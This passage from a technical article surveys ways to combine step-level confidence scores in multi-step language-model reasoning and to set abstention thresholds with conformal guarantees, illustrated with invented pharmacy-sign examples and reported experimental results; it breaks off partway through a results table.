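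Those figures are for final answers, and a score that works for answers may fail for steps. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested P(True) as a way to find faulty steps and reported AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.53 for three models on three datasets. The models and questions differ from those in the search experiments, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Developers should still test a confidence score on steps before combining step scores.

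### Product, minimum and bounds

Suppose that, for the version of the pharmacy sign with no poster and a footnote about Saturdays, the assistant's confidence is 0.95 in the pharmacy's name, 0.90 in its claim that the sign gives opening hours, and 0.60 in its reading of the Saturday rule. Suppose also that these numbers are calibrated and that a sub-answer counts as right only if the photo supports it.

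If the steps fail independently, the probability that all three are right is their product:

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.513

*End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (Dang, Le and Nguyen, 2026) describes a system that grades a chatbot's answers. A language model asks itself a few questions about each answer and states a confidence at every step. The system multiplies these confidences and passes cases with a low product to a person. The product keeps falling as the chain gets longer. Three steps at 0.95 give 0.86 and seven give 0.70, so a threshold of 0.8 would flag the longer chain even though none of its steps looks weaker. Flagging it is reasonable if each step adds a new risk of error, but not if the model has spread one judgment over several sentences.

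Without any assumption about dependence, the three confidences only fix a range. The steps have failure probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. In the worst case, no two steps ever fail together, so some step fails with probability 0.55 and the chain is right with probability 0.45. In the best case, the first two steps fail only when the Saturday step fails too, and the chain is right with probability 0.60. For n steps with confidences c₁ to c_n, the general limits are

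max(0, c₁ + … + c_n − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all steps right) ≤ min(c₁, …, c_n)

The upper limit is the confidence of the weakest step. Some systems use this minimum as their score, which has the advantage of pointing to the step that needs another look. But it ignores how many weak steps there are, and the range can be very wide:

| Step confidences | Lower limit | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.513 | 0.60 |
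| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.60 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.599 | 0.95 |

Multiplying the confidences of the steps gives the wrong confidence for the chain when errors share a cause. Suppose an assistant reads three facts from one photo, and the only source of error is blur from a shaky hand. In 80% of photos the text is sharp and all three readings are right, and in the other 20% all three are wrong. Each reading deserves a confidence of 0.8, and so does the whole chain. Multiplying the three confidences gives 0.512, which is too low because it counts the risk of blur three times.

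Another chain might take its three facts from a photo, a calendar and a phone directory, each right 85% of the time and independent of the others. Its product is 0.614, which is also how often the chain is right. If chains must be right at least 70% of the time, the system should accept the single-photo chain and reject the three-source chain. No threshold on the product can do that, because the three-source chain has the higher product.

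Independence is not needed if each confidence takes the earlier steps as right:

P(all right) = P(1 right) × P(2 right, given 1) × P(3 right, given 1 and 2)

For the photo with the shaky hand, this gives 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8. To get such numbers, a developer has to measure how often each step is right in chains where the earlier steps were right. Scores collected for each step in isolation can't be used for this.

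A shared cause can also distort the confidences themselves. If the assistant tends to assume that Saturday hours match weekday hours, it may do so in all ten runs, and self-consistency will then give the wrong answer a confidence of 1. Even the lower limit will be too high, because it is calculated from that confidence.

### A right answer from a broken chain

The calculations so far estimate the probability that every step is right, which can be called chain confidence. The probability that the final answer is right, or answer confidence, is higher, because a broken chain sometimes ends in the right place. If s is the chain confidence and g is the chance that a broken chain still gives the right answer, then, provided that a chain with no faulty step always gives the right answer,

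answer confidence = s + (1 − s) · g

The patient is asking whether the pharmacy is open at 7 p.m., so the answer is yes or no. If a chain with a wrong step still reaches the right answer half the time, confidence in the answer is 0.513 + 0.487 × 0.5, or about 0.76.

A system meant to give supported answers should use the 0.513, because the other 24 points come entirely from chains with a faulty sub-answer. With no support, s would be 0, but answer confidence on a yes-or-no question would still be 0.5. If only being right matters, answer confidence is the better measure. In either case, the calculation should include the final inference and leave out any step the answer doesn't rely on.

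The value of g depends on the type of question. Among the chains that Pham and colleagues selected for their test set, about half of those with an unsupported step ended in the right answer. Lucky answers are probably rarer when the answer is a name or a date. Liu, Fu and Wu gave nine models the passages and sub-questions for 2,417 MuSiQue questions and sorted the models' errors by type. Depending on the model, they classified 2.4% to 7.1% of all questions as having a wrong intermediate answer but a right final one. These figures don't give g directly, because they are shares of all questions and exclude cases with other faults.

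Most of the experiments below compare confidence with whether the final answer is right. A method that accurately estimates the probability that every step is correct can therefore score worse when a chain with a wrong step still reaches the right answer.

### A Bayesian network over stages

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain quantities, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the quantities leading into it. In July 2026, Donaldson and colleagues built one for a search system with three stages: a planner, an evaluator that judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and a generator that writes the answer.

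The method scores the planner and the evaluator by running each stage again several times and measuring how far the new outputs are from the original one in a numerical representation of meaning. The generator's score is P(True). The network counts the answer as OK only if all three stages are OK. If the stages were independent, the probability that the answer is OK would be the product of the probabilities that each stage is OK.

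The test ran two older models on 200 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and 200 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that each take several inferences to answer.

| Dataset and model | AUROC of P(True) alone | AUROC of the network |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.715 | 0.724 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.588 | 0.559 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.621 | 0.608 |

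On StrategyQA, asking the model about its final answer worked slightly better than the network. The planner's and evaluator's scores were worse than chance there, and the strict rule cannot give them less weight. On HotpotQA the network was ahead by one or two points, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 questions.

The network's calibration differed much more between the datasets. On HotpotQA, the average gap between its confidence and the actual results was 0.14 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.11 for GPT-4.1-Nano, at most about half the gap for P(True). On StrategyQA, the gap was 0.48 and 0.49, worse than P(True). Donaldson and colleagues attribute this to the strict rule, which predicts failure too often. The yes-or-no format probably adds to the gap, because the network estimates something close to chain confidence and many broken chains still give the right answer. A pessimistic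 score may have fitted HotpotQA better because the models got far more of those questions wrong.

### A Bayesian network over sub-questions

In October 2026, Liu, Fu and Wu applied the idea to the question itself. Each node in their graph is a sub-question, and a link means that one sub-question needs the answer to another. Their method, Sampled BN, works as follows:

1. The model answers each sub-question that needs no earlier answer ten times, and the frequencies of its answers serve as probabilities.
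2. For each combination of earlier answers that occurred, the model answers the next sub-question ten times with those answers filled in.
3. The program multiplies the probabilities along every route through the graph and adds up the routes that end in the same final answer.

Consider again the question of where the founder of Ashdown Pharmacy was born, with invented frequencies. The model names Clara Voss as the founder in eight runs and Edwin Ashdown in two. Given Voss, it answers "Austria" in six of ten runs, and given Ashdown, in one of ten. The confidence in "Austria" is

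0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

The second step's probabilities depend on the first step's answer, so the method does not treat the steps as independent. It would still miss a cause outside the graph, such as a misleading document that affects two branches. The sum also includes 0.02 from runs with the wrong founder, so it measures confidence in the answer, whether or not the steps behind it are right. A system that needs a supported answer should count only the 0.48 from the route through Clara Voss. The difference between the sum and this figure could be much larger on yes-or-no questions.

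Liu, Fu and Wu compared this calculation with the simpler option of putting the graph in the prompt and letting the model reason with it. Both versions received the correct graph from the dataset. The baselines were self-consistency over ten chains of thought, without a graph, and a single stated confidence. The tests covered MuSiQue and 498 questions from another multi-hop dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA. The figures are AUROC:

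| Method | MuSiQue, Llama-3.1-70B | MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Llama-3.1-70B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.686 | 0.672 | 0.721 | 0.636 |
| Self-consistency, no graph | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.715 | 0.723 |
| Self-consistency, graph in the prompt | 0.764 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.621 |
| Sampled BN, graph in the calculation | 0.795 | 0.756 | 0.706 | 0.611 |

With Llama on MuSiQue, the prompt version did no better than plain self-consistency, while the calculation beat it by three points, a statistically significant difference. In the other three settings, plain self-consistency beat the calculation. Stated confidence was the weakest method on MuSiQue, but it slightly beat self-consistency with Llama on 2WikiMultiHopQA, although the paper calls it consistently the weakest.

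To achieve this gain, Sampled BN generated an average of 41 answers per question with Llama, compared with ten for self-consistency. The study did not test whether 41 plain samples would do as well. On four-hop questions, Sampled BN found the exact answer 39.3% of the time, compared with 50.4% for self-consistency, because wrong early answers feed into later steps.

A real system also has to build the graph itself. When Llama supplied the links between given sub-questions, it got them wrong in about a fifth of cases. On 446 questions with a usable but incorrect graph, Sampled BN's AUROC fell from 0.755 to 0.738, and the overlap between its answers and the reference answers fell from 65.7% to 59.9%. When the graph was put in the prompt instead, the overlap hardly changed, presumably because a model can ignore a bad link there.

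Sampled BN was also overconfident. It gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to a wrong answer on 11.0% of the MuSiQue questions. With only ten samples, the method can miss a possible answer, which then gets a probability of 0. Adding one imaginary sample for each possible answer reduced the rate of these confident errors to 7.0% and lowered the AUROC by only half a point.

Unlike a whole-answer score, the calculation can help locate an error. In 70% of the questions with a wrong final answer, the error began at the least confident step. A random guess would often be right too, since the questions have at most four hops, but a system that tries to repair its answer or ask for help needs some indication of where to start.

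### Stepwise confidence attribution

In a method published in May 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues look for faulty steps by comparing many solutions to the same problem. Correct solutions may differ in order and wording but usually reach the same intermediate results, so the method gives high confidence to steps that correct solutions share.

In the simple version, a model solves the problem 20 times, and the program keeps the solutions whose final answer is known to be right. It then compares a step t with every step in each of these solutions, using an entailment model or a measure of similar meaning:

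confidence(t) = average over right solutions of (best match for t in that solution)

One can also use the average match within each solution instead of the best one. The second version, called GIBS, represents each solution as a graph and finds the largest part it shares with correct ones. A small neural network learns from 2,000 such graphs to predict which steps belong to the shared part. It needs known answers for training, but not to score new solutions.

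On MoreHopQA, a multi-hop dataset, GIBS had an AUROC of 0.65 for steps by Llama-3.1-8B, 0.81 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.66 for Phi-4-reasoning. The best score based on the models' own probabilities had AUROCs of 0.55, 0.61 and 0.60, respectively. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the simple version with an entailment model beat GIBS for two of the three models. Competition mathematics was harder, and GIBS stayed below 0.60 for two models.

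These scores can rank steps, but a developer would need to recalibrate them before multiplying them or using them in a bound. The paper's conclusion calls them well calibrated, but the average gap between the GIBS scores and the actual results was between 0.18 and 0.41.

Correct answers are often unknown, so Liu, Chen and colleagues also trained GIBS on solutions that agreed with the majority answer. On MoreHopQA, the AUROC hardly changed for Phi-4-reasoning, whose majority solutions overlapped by about 80% with the correct ones. For Llama, the overlap was only 28%, and the AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.57.

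The majority answer is a risky substitute when a system must decide whether to abstain, because runs can easily agree on an unsupported answer to an unanswerable question. If most runs copy the weekday hours to Saturday, that step gets a high score because it is part of the consensus. The method finds steps that are unusual among accepted solutions, so a system would still need to compare the steps with the evidence.

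The step scores did help models correct wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues asked models to retry MoreHopQA questions they had answered wrongly. Adding the step scores to the message that the answer was wrong raised the success rate by up to 13.5%. A deployed system would first have to find out that its answer was wrong.

### Changing a step and running the search again

A system can take the steps into account without giving each one a score. Soudani and colleagues do this for search agents with a method called R2C. The agent first answers the question normally. The program then picks a random point in the reasoning and makes one of three changes:

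- It rewords the search query.
- It tells the agent to treat the information found so far as unhelpful and to search again.
- It has the agent check whether the final answer is right and whether the documents support it.

The agent continues from there to a new answer, and the program repeats this ten times. The confidence is the share of new answers that match the original. In the Ashdown example, a reworded query might return a biography that lists Budapest as Clara Voss's birthplace. If the answer changes in half the runs, "Austria" gets a confidence of 0.5.

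R2C had an average AUROC of 0.82, five points above P(True) and eight above ordinary self-consistency. A comparison method that kept all the retrieved documents and regenerated only the end of the reasoning reached 0.71. This fits the explanation that part of the uncertainty comes from the search, since runs that share the same poor documents can agree on the same wrong answer. R2C retrieved about 25 different documents per question, versus 16 for the other methods, and with about three changed runs it matched the results the other methods got with ten.

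Soudani and colleagues also used the scores to decide when to abstain. R2C made the right choice between answering and abstaining 80.3% of the time on average, against 74.3% for self-consistency and 72.8% for P(True). But the agents were wrong so often that abstaining on every question would have been correct 72.0% of the time, based on the accuracies in the same paper. On MuSiQue, where the agents answered only 10% to 17% of questions correctly, R2C averaged 87.4%, against 87.2% for always abstaining. R2C's advantage over always abstaining came from the two easier datasets, PopQA and HotpotQA.

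### Several vision models on one image

Agreement can also come from different models. Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *CUSP*, published in September 2026, have several vision-language models answer a question about an image ten times each. A program groups replies that mean the same thing, calculates how often each model gives each answer, and averages these frequencies over the models. It then measures how spread out the answers are, using entropy, which is 0 when all replies agree. The total splits exactly into two parts:

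entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within the models + disagreement between the models

Suppose two models try to read the Saturday closing time. If each answers "eight" half the time and "six" the other half, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it from variation within each model. If one always answers "eight" and the other always answers "six", the total is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement between the models. In that case, querying either model again would not help, but a third model or a person could settle the matter. If both always answer "eight" because both use the weekday hours, the total is 0. Yu and colleagues warn that models may share a misconception, so low disagreement does not mean that an answer is correct.

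The tests used groups of three models on 600 questions from two sets of science and university-level image questions. Total entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.76 for small models and 0.91 for larger open ones. For commercial models, the disagreement part of the entropy predicted errors best, with an AUROC of 0.82, and total entropy scored half a point lower than a simple score based on one vote per model. Simple voting was also slightly better for pairs of small models, while the full method gained more from larger groups.

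In a separate multi-step experiment, a text-only model collected evidence from three small vision models over three rounds, then answered 63 of 100 questions correctly. Averaged over the rounds, CUSP's total entropy predicted the 37 errors with an AUROC of 0.608, and simple vote entropy reached 0.610. When Yu and colleagues used only the most uncertain round, the figures were 0.619 and 0.606. Both methods were only modestly better than chance, and with only 37 errors, the small differences between them are weak evidence that either is better. The scores measure uncertainty in what the vision models report, so they cannot detect a mistake that the text model makes when it combines consistent reports.

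## Choosing the threshold for giving an answer

Chow's rule gives the threshold directly if the confidence is calibrated and the developer can put a number on how bad a mistake is. Many of the combined scores only rank answers, so a score of 0.8 might mean a 60% or a 95% chance of being right. In that case, the developer can set the threshold by counting errors on a calibration set, which is a set of questions with known answers held back for this purpose.

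The number of errors in a test depends partly on luck. If a developer picks the lowest threshold that keeps errors to 5% on 200 questions, the error rate on new questions tends to be slightly higher, because the threshold was chosen to fit those 200.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, adds a small safety margin to the count. This guarantees a limit on the probability that the system will answer the next question and get it wrong. Abstaining never counts as an error.

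Let n be the number of calibration questions and α the limit. Let W(λ) be the number of calibration questions that the system gets wrong when it answers only if its confidence is above λ. Raising λ can turn a wrong answer into an abstention but never the reverse, so W(λ) can only fall or stay the same. The method picks the lowest λ for which

W(λ) / n ≤ α − (1 − α) / n

Multiplying both sides by n gives W(λ) ≤ α(n + 1) − 1. With 200 questions and a limit of 5%, the right side is 0.05 × 201 − 1 = 9.05, so the threshold must leave at most 9 wrong answers, one fewer than 5% of 200.

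This works because the next question can be treated as if it were shuffled in with the 200 calibration questions. If the system answers at most 10 of the 201 wrongly, the chance that the next question is one of those is at most 10 in 201, or just under 5%. The developer does not yet know whether the system will answer the next question correctly, so the method counts it as an error and allows at most nine errors in the calibration set.

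The argument needs no assumption about the model or its confidence score, but it requires the questions to be exchangeable, meaning that the new question could just as well have been any of the calibration questions. It also requires at least 19 calibration questions for a 5% limit and at least 99 for a 1% limit. With fewer, the system has to abstain on everything, even if it answered every calibration question correctly.

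### Answered and wrong, or wrong among the answered

The guarantee applies to the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, which equals coverage times selective risk. A patient who has just received an answer cares more about selective risk.

If the system answers 40% of questions and stays within the 5% limit, its selective risk can be as high as 0.05 / 0.40 = 12.5%. At 10% coverage, half of its answers could be wrong.

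A system can even meet the limit without being able to recognise its errors. Suppose it gets 30% of questions wrong when it answers them all. If it answers only a randomly chosen sixth of the questions, it will answer 5% of all questions wrongly, but 30% of its answers will still be wrong.

Conformal risk control can't be applied to selective risk in the same way, because selective risk does not always fall as the threshold rises. If one of ten answers is wrong and a higher threshold removes a correct answer, the risk rises from 10% to about 11%.

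A health service that wants to limit how many patients it misinforms might reasonably limit wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If each answer has to be reliable, the developer needs to limit selective risk, the error rate among only the questions the system answers. Setting that limit takes more data.

### Weighted voting with a calibrated threshold

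*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, May 2026) applied conformal risk control to a weighted form of self-consistency. A model writes 16 chains of thought for each question. A second model, trained to rate replies, gives each chain a score q, and the chain's answer gets a vote of weight e^q. The confidence is the leading answer's share of the total weight.

On one competition problem, only one of the 16 chains finished, and it had the right answer, 501. The other 15 ran out of tokens, and the program took the last number in each as its answer. The leading answer was 3, with 36% of the weight. This was below the calibrated threshold of 48.9%, so the system abstained.

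The paper's main result comes from testing DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With a limit of 10%, the system abstained on just under 5% of the questions and was right on 90.1% of those it answered. Weighted voting without abstention was right 87.4% of the time, and ordinary majority voting 82.3%. The table converts the published rates into counts per 1,000 questions.

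| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 823 | 177 | 0 |
| Weighted vote | 874 | 126 | 0 |
| Weighted vote, 10% limit | 857 | 94 | 49 |
| Weighted vote, 5% limit | 760 | 41 | 199 |

With the 10% limit, the 49 abstentions removed 32 wrong answers and 17 right ones, so about two in three prevented an error. Under Chow's penalty of L points for a wrong answer, abstaining in these cases is worthwhile when L is above 17/32, or about 0.5. Tightening the limit to 5% adds 150 abstentions, which remove about 53 more wrong answers and 97 more right ones. The stricter limit is therefore worthwhile only if L is above 1.8.

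Most of the improvement over majority voting in this example comes from the weights rather than from abstaining, which was unusual. In the comparison's four other pairings of model and dataset, weighting alone changed accuracy by at most slightly more than one percentage point. On the hardest competition problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 53.4% with weighted voting to 83.2% with abstention, but it answered only 55% of the questions.

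On average, the share of all questions that the system answered wrongly stayed close to the limit, as the theory predicts. But a developer has only one calibration set. Gu and colleagues repeated the test on those hard problems with a 5% limit, using 20 random divisions into calibration and test questions. The rate on the test questions averaged 4.6% but was above 5% in nine of the 20 divisions.

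### When abstaining raises accuracy

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are random numbers, but abstaining is then useless. For it to raise accuracy, right answers must pass the threshold more often than wrong ones. Gu and colleagues call this score separability and derive the size of the gain. Let p be the accuracy without abstention. Then

gain in accuracy = p(1 − p) × (share of right answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass) / coverage

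In the GSM8K example with the 10% limit, 857 of 874 right answers passed (0.981), as did 94 of 126 wrong answers (0.746). The gain is 0.874 × 0.126 × 0.235 / 0.951, or about 2.7 percentage points, which matches the rise from 87.4% to 90.1%. If right and wrong answers pass at the same rate, the gain is zero, and if wrong answers pass at a higher rate, abstaining lowers accuracy.

A developer can estimate all these quantities from the calibration set before releasing the system. In the experiments, the gains predicted this way were mostly within two points of the actual gains on the test questions. The factor p(1 − p) also shows why a very accurate model, which has few errors to remove, gains less from abstention.

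Separation was much weaker on HotpotQA's multi-hop questions. With a limit of 5%, Qwen3-1.7B answered about 15% of them and got 4.8% of all questions wrong, which was within the limit. But nearly a third of the answers it gave were wrong, and a developer who checked only the guaranteed rate would miss this.

### Certifying selective risk with few labels

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, October 2026) examines guarantees on selective risk when labelled questions are scarce. The guarantee sets a limit α on selective risk and allows a probability δ, set at 10%, that the procedure picks a threshold that breaks the limit. For each candidate threshold, the procedure counts the calibration answers above it and the errors among them, then calculates how high the true risk could plausibly be. If that figure is at most α, the procedure certifies the threshold. If no threshold passes, the system abstains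 on everything.

Even if every answer above a threshold is correct, there must be enough of them to show that the risk is below the limit. If the true risk were 10%, k answers would all be right with probability 0.9^k, which first drops below 10% at k = 22. The standard procedure tries up to 20 thresholds, any of which could pass by luck, so it allows each one a failure probability of only 0.5%. This raises the minimum to 51 answers without an error, or 104 for a risk limit of 5%. Only answers above the threshold count, so the calibration set usually has to be much larger.

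Balaji tested seven open models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K. Each had between 67 and 158 calibration questions, a realistic number when an expert has to grade every answer. Four of the seven had fewer than 104 questions in total. At a limit of 5%, coverage was below 0.1% for every score tested.

Because fixed error limits were so hard to certify, the main tests set limits relative to each model's ordinary error rate. With the limit at three quarters of that rate, the standard procedure accepted an average of 5% of answers. Such a limit can be very loose. If a model answers only 33% of questions correctly, it would allow half of the accepted answers to be wrong.

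A revised procedure raised average coverage at this limit from 5% to 16%. It fixes the thresholds in advance using separate training questions. It starts with a threshold strict enough to have a good chance of passing but loose enough to let through the minimum number of answers, then tests looser ones in order until one fails. It can certify a threshold that breaks the limit only if the first such threshold it tests passes, which has a probability of at most 10%, so it doesn't need to divide the 10% among the thresholds.

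The 16% is an average over all random draws of the calibration set, including those that produced no certificate. The revised procedure produced a certificate in 28% of draws, compared with 10% for the standard one, and coverage in those 28% averaged about 58%. A developer with one small calibration set can therefore expect either a useful threshold or none.

Rare certificates create another problem. The 10% failure probability counts all draws of the calibration set, and a draw without a certificate cannot fail. If P is the probability that the procedure issues a certificate, then

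probability that an issued certificate is wrong ≤ δ / P

Suppose 1,000 developers each collect a calibration set and 100 of them obtain a certificate. All 100 certificates could be wrong without breaking the guarantee, because the other 900 developers, who received no certificate, count as successes. In one of Balaji's simulations, the standard procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. In most settings, though, the typical wrong certificate allowed a risk only 4% to 12% above the limit, so with a limit of 10% the actual risk would be roughly 11%.

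How much more labels help depends on the confidence score. In a simulation of a model with an ordinary error rate of 16% and an error limit of 12%, the revised procedure needed about 200 calibration questions to issue a certificate in most draws when the score had an AUROC of 0.76. It needed about 500 to cover half the answers. With an AUROC of 0.66, it covered less than half even with 3,000 questions. Several of the scores described earlier for search agents and reasoning chains have AUROCs between these two values or lower.

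### Keeping the supported part of an answer

The system described so far either releases its whole answer or withholds it. But when only the last step lacks support, the earlier steps may still be useful. A method by Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) splits a reply into claims and deletes the doubtful ones. It can delete a claim but keep another that depends on it.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) treats a reply as a graph whose nodes are claims, with arrows leading to each claim from the claims it rests on. A reply has coherent factuality if every claim follows from the question, accepted facts and the claims before it. If a system must answer from documents, those documents could serve as the accepted facts.

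GPT-4o draws the graph. To score the claims, GPT-4 writes five other replies to the same question, and a claim's risk is the share of those replies that don't contain it. The program keeps the claims whose risk is at or below a threshold, then goes through them in order and deletes any whose supporting claims are missing.

Suppose a user asks whether the founder of Ashdown Pharmacy was born outside Britain. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.3 and the reply contains four claims:

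| Claim | Rests on | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clara Voss founded Ashdown Pharmacy | The documents | 0 | Kept |
| 2. Voss studied in Vienna | The documents | 0.2 | Kept |
| 3. Voss was born in Austria | Claim 2 | 0.6 | Deleted for its risk |
| 4. The founder was born outside Britain | Claims 1 and 3 | 0.2 | Deleted because claim 3 is missing |

Claim 4 has a low risk because most of the other replies name a country outside Britain, though they disagree on which one. A filter that looked at each claim separately would keep it. The user would then read that Voss founded the pharmacy, studied in Vienna and was born abroad, which sounds convincing even though the documents don't give her birthplace.

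With the graph, the system returns only the first two claims. The method only deletes text, but the system could use the record of deletions to add that it found no evidence of where Voss was born. The response would then be a partial answer that explicitly abstains on the final question.

The threshold comes from the same kind of count as before. With 200 calibration replies and a limit of 5%, at most nine of the filtered replies may contain a claim that is wrong or has lost its support. The next filtered reply then has at least a 95% probability of being coherently factual. An empty reply also counts as a success, so this guarantee, too, does not ensure that any of the answer remains after filtering.

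In tests on competition mathematics, the method kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of the replies had to be coherently factual. At that level, 64% of the error-free replies contained the correct final answer. The others were partial answers at best, because an error-free reply cannot contain a wrong final answer.

The surviving claims can also help with a second attempt. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT the filtered replies and asked it to fill in the gaps. At the 10% limit, the new replies had an error rate of about 11%, compared with 28% for the original replies. When GPT was given replies filtered claim by claim, the error rate was about 17%.

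The method depends on people judging the calibration replies correctly. It also depends on the graph, since a poor one can make the method delete too much or keep a claim without the claims that support it. GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long replies with many claims. On a second dataset, of verbal reasoning problems, the share of sound replies did not always match the target. The researchers suspect that the cause was faulty graphs or the less thorough human labels they used for that dataset.

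The same approach could help with photos. The pharmacy assistant could report the weekday hours and leave out the Saturday conclusion if a separate check has confirmed that the weekday line is legible. In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) adapted the method to physics questions with images, but reached 50.1% accuracy, barely above the 49.8% they report for DeepSeek-R1.

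### When the guarantees fail

All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Gu and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails. They set a threshold on GSM8K and used it on harder competition problems. With an error limit of 10%, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answered 26.1% of the new problems wrongly, and the small Gemma 4 model 40.9%. When they instead set the threshold on the competition problems and used it on GSM8K, Gemma answered only 9% of the GSM8K problems, although it could have answered most of them correctly.

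Setting a new threshold with 25 labelled problems from the new dataset brought both models back under the limit on the harder problems. Coverage on those problems was 41% for the DeepSeek model and 19% for Gemma.

Balaji found a similar pattern on other benchmarks for selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers. This risk exceeded the limit in 40 of 45 cases where the new task was harder and in none of the 27 where it was easier. It was typically 94% of the error rate with no threshold, so the confidence score had also lost most of its value.

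A change in the share of unanswerable questions has the same effect. The mathematics benchmarks in these tests contain only problems with known answers, so a threshold set on them carries no guarantee for questions with missing information. A developer needs to include such questions in the calibration set about as often as users ask them, and count any definite answer to them as an error.

An adversary can break the assumption by searching for inputs for which wrong answers get high confidence. Neither study tested such inputs, but Balaji tested a milder form of pressure, in which the system writes up to 32 chains of thought and keeps the one with the highest score. This selection also favours wrong answers that score highly. For Qwen3-4B with a probe as the score, the risk among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the limit. Those figures come from the roughly 5% of trials that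 produced a certificate, and the risk did not rise with the same kind of probe on another model. A user who rewords a question until the system stops abstaining applies similar pressure.

Wrong labels can make a threshold too strict or too lax. On competition problems, there were 35 cases out of 1,300 in which all 16 chains by Qwen3-14B agreed on an answer that the grading program marked wrong. These answers had a confidence of 1, so no threshold short of total abstention could remove them. With an error limit of 2%, the system abstained on every question in 18 of 20 trials. But at least 24 of the 35 answers were right, and the program had rejected them for reasons such as being written as −1/4 instead of −0.25.

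Marking a wrong answer as correct is more dangerous than the reverse. If the answer key accepts an outdated closing time, that error goes uncounted, and the true error rate can exceed the limit. The labels also determine what the guarantee covers. If it is meant to cover whether answers are supported by the evidence, someone has to check each calibration answer against that evidence as well as the answer key.

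A low average error rate can hide a group of users for whom the system works badly. Suppose 900 of 1,000 photos show printed signs and 100 show handwritten ones. If the assistant gives wrong answers for 18 of the printed signs and 32 of the handwritten ones, the overall error rate is 5%, but the rate for handwritten signs is 32%.

A developer who can identify the groups in advance can set a separate threshold for each, as Fumera and colleagues proposed for classes of images. Each group then needs its own calibration questions. The formula requires at least 19 per group for a 5% limit, but with so few, the model answers only a small share of questions. On the hardest competition problems, Qwen3-8B answered 22% of questions with 20 calibration questions and 45% with 200. With 20, it abstained on every question in half of the trials.

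## Stopping early, searching further and handing over

A system can use a calibrated threshold to decide whether to release a finished answer, but by then it may have generated thousands of tokens of reasoning that went wrong at the second step. If the system is still working when a step looks weak, it can stop and abstain, search for more evidence, or hand the question to someone else.

### Stopping when success becomes unlikely

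Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, derived a rule for stopping in the middle of a chain of thought. They presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward r between 0 and 1. Let V be the probability that the final answer will be right, given the question and everything the model has written so far. V is also the reward the model can expect if it carries on to the end. The rule, which the system applies before every new token, is

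abstain as soon as V < r

The reward r for abstaining sets the same trade-off as the penalty L for a wrong answer in Chow's rule. Chow's rule scores a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Adding L to each score and dividing by 1 + L gives 1, L/(1 + L) and 0, so r = L/(1 + L). With L = 4, r is 0.8. Davidov and colleagues in effect apply Chow's rule at every token instead of once at the end.

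If the system knows V exactly, as their proofs assume, stopping by the rule never earns less on average than finishing every answer, and it earns more if V ever drops below r. It also does at least as well as a single check before the reasoning starts. To guarantee the same for a single check later on, say after 100 tokens, they must also assume that once V has fallen below r, it does not recover before that check.

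Recovery matters because V leaves out the option of abstaining later. Suppose r is 0.5 and the pharmacy assistant has made a doubtful reading of the sign, so V is 0.4. Its next step would be to zoom in on the line, which would raise V to 1 in 40% of cases and lower it to 0 in the rest. The rule abstains immediately because V is below r, and earns 0.5. A system that zoomed in first could answer if V rose to 1 and abstain if it fell to 0, earning 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average.

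The scoring does not penalize token use, so by this measure alone, waiting until the end would always be at least as good as stopping early. The benefit of stopping early is the computation it saves, which a developer has to weigh separately.

Davidov and colleagues also prove that no rule can do better than theirs if the underlying model is the best possible. Such a model would write a correct answer whenever one exists, so we can infer little about real models from this result.

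### Estimating V

A developer has to estimate V in practice. Davidov and colleagues let a model finish many solutions, graded each one as right or wrong, and trained a small neural network to predict the grade from the model's activations. They labeled every token in a solution with the grade of its final answer. If seven in ten solutions that pass through similar activations reach the right answer, the network's best prediction at that point is 0.7, which is V. The network has about 10,000 parameters, so running it at every token takes very little compute.

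In most of the tests, the researchers set the threshold r so that the model would abstain on a chosen share of held-out questions. The actual share on new questions was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. This method requires only a good ranking of the solutions, whereas deriving r from a penalty requires calibrated estimates.

The tests used two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini, on school mathematics from GSM8K and competition problems from OlympiadBench. For comparison, other methods made one check, either before the reasoning or after the first 20 tokens (100 for competition problems). On the competition problems, with the models abstaining 90% of the time, the share of given answers that were right was as follows:

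| Model | No abstention | Best method with one check | Check at every token |
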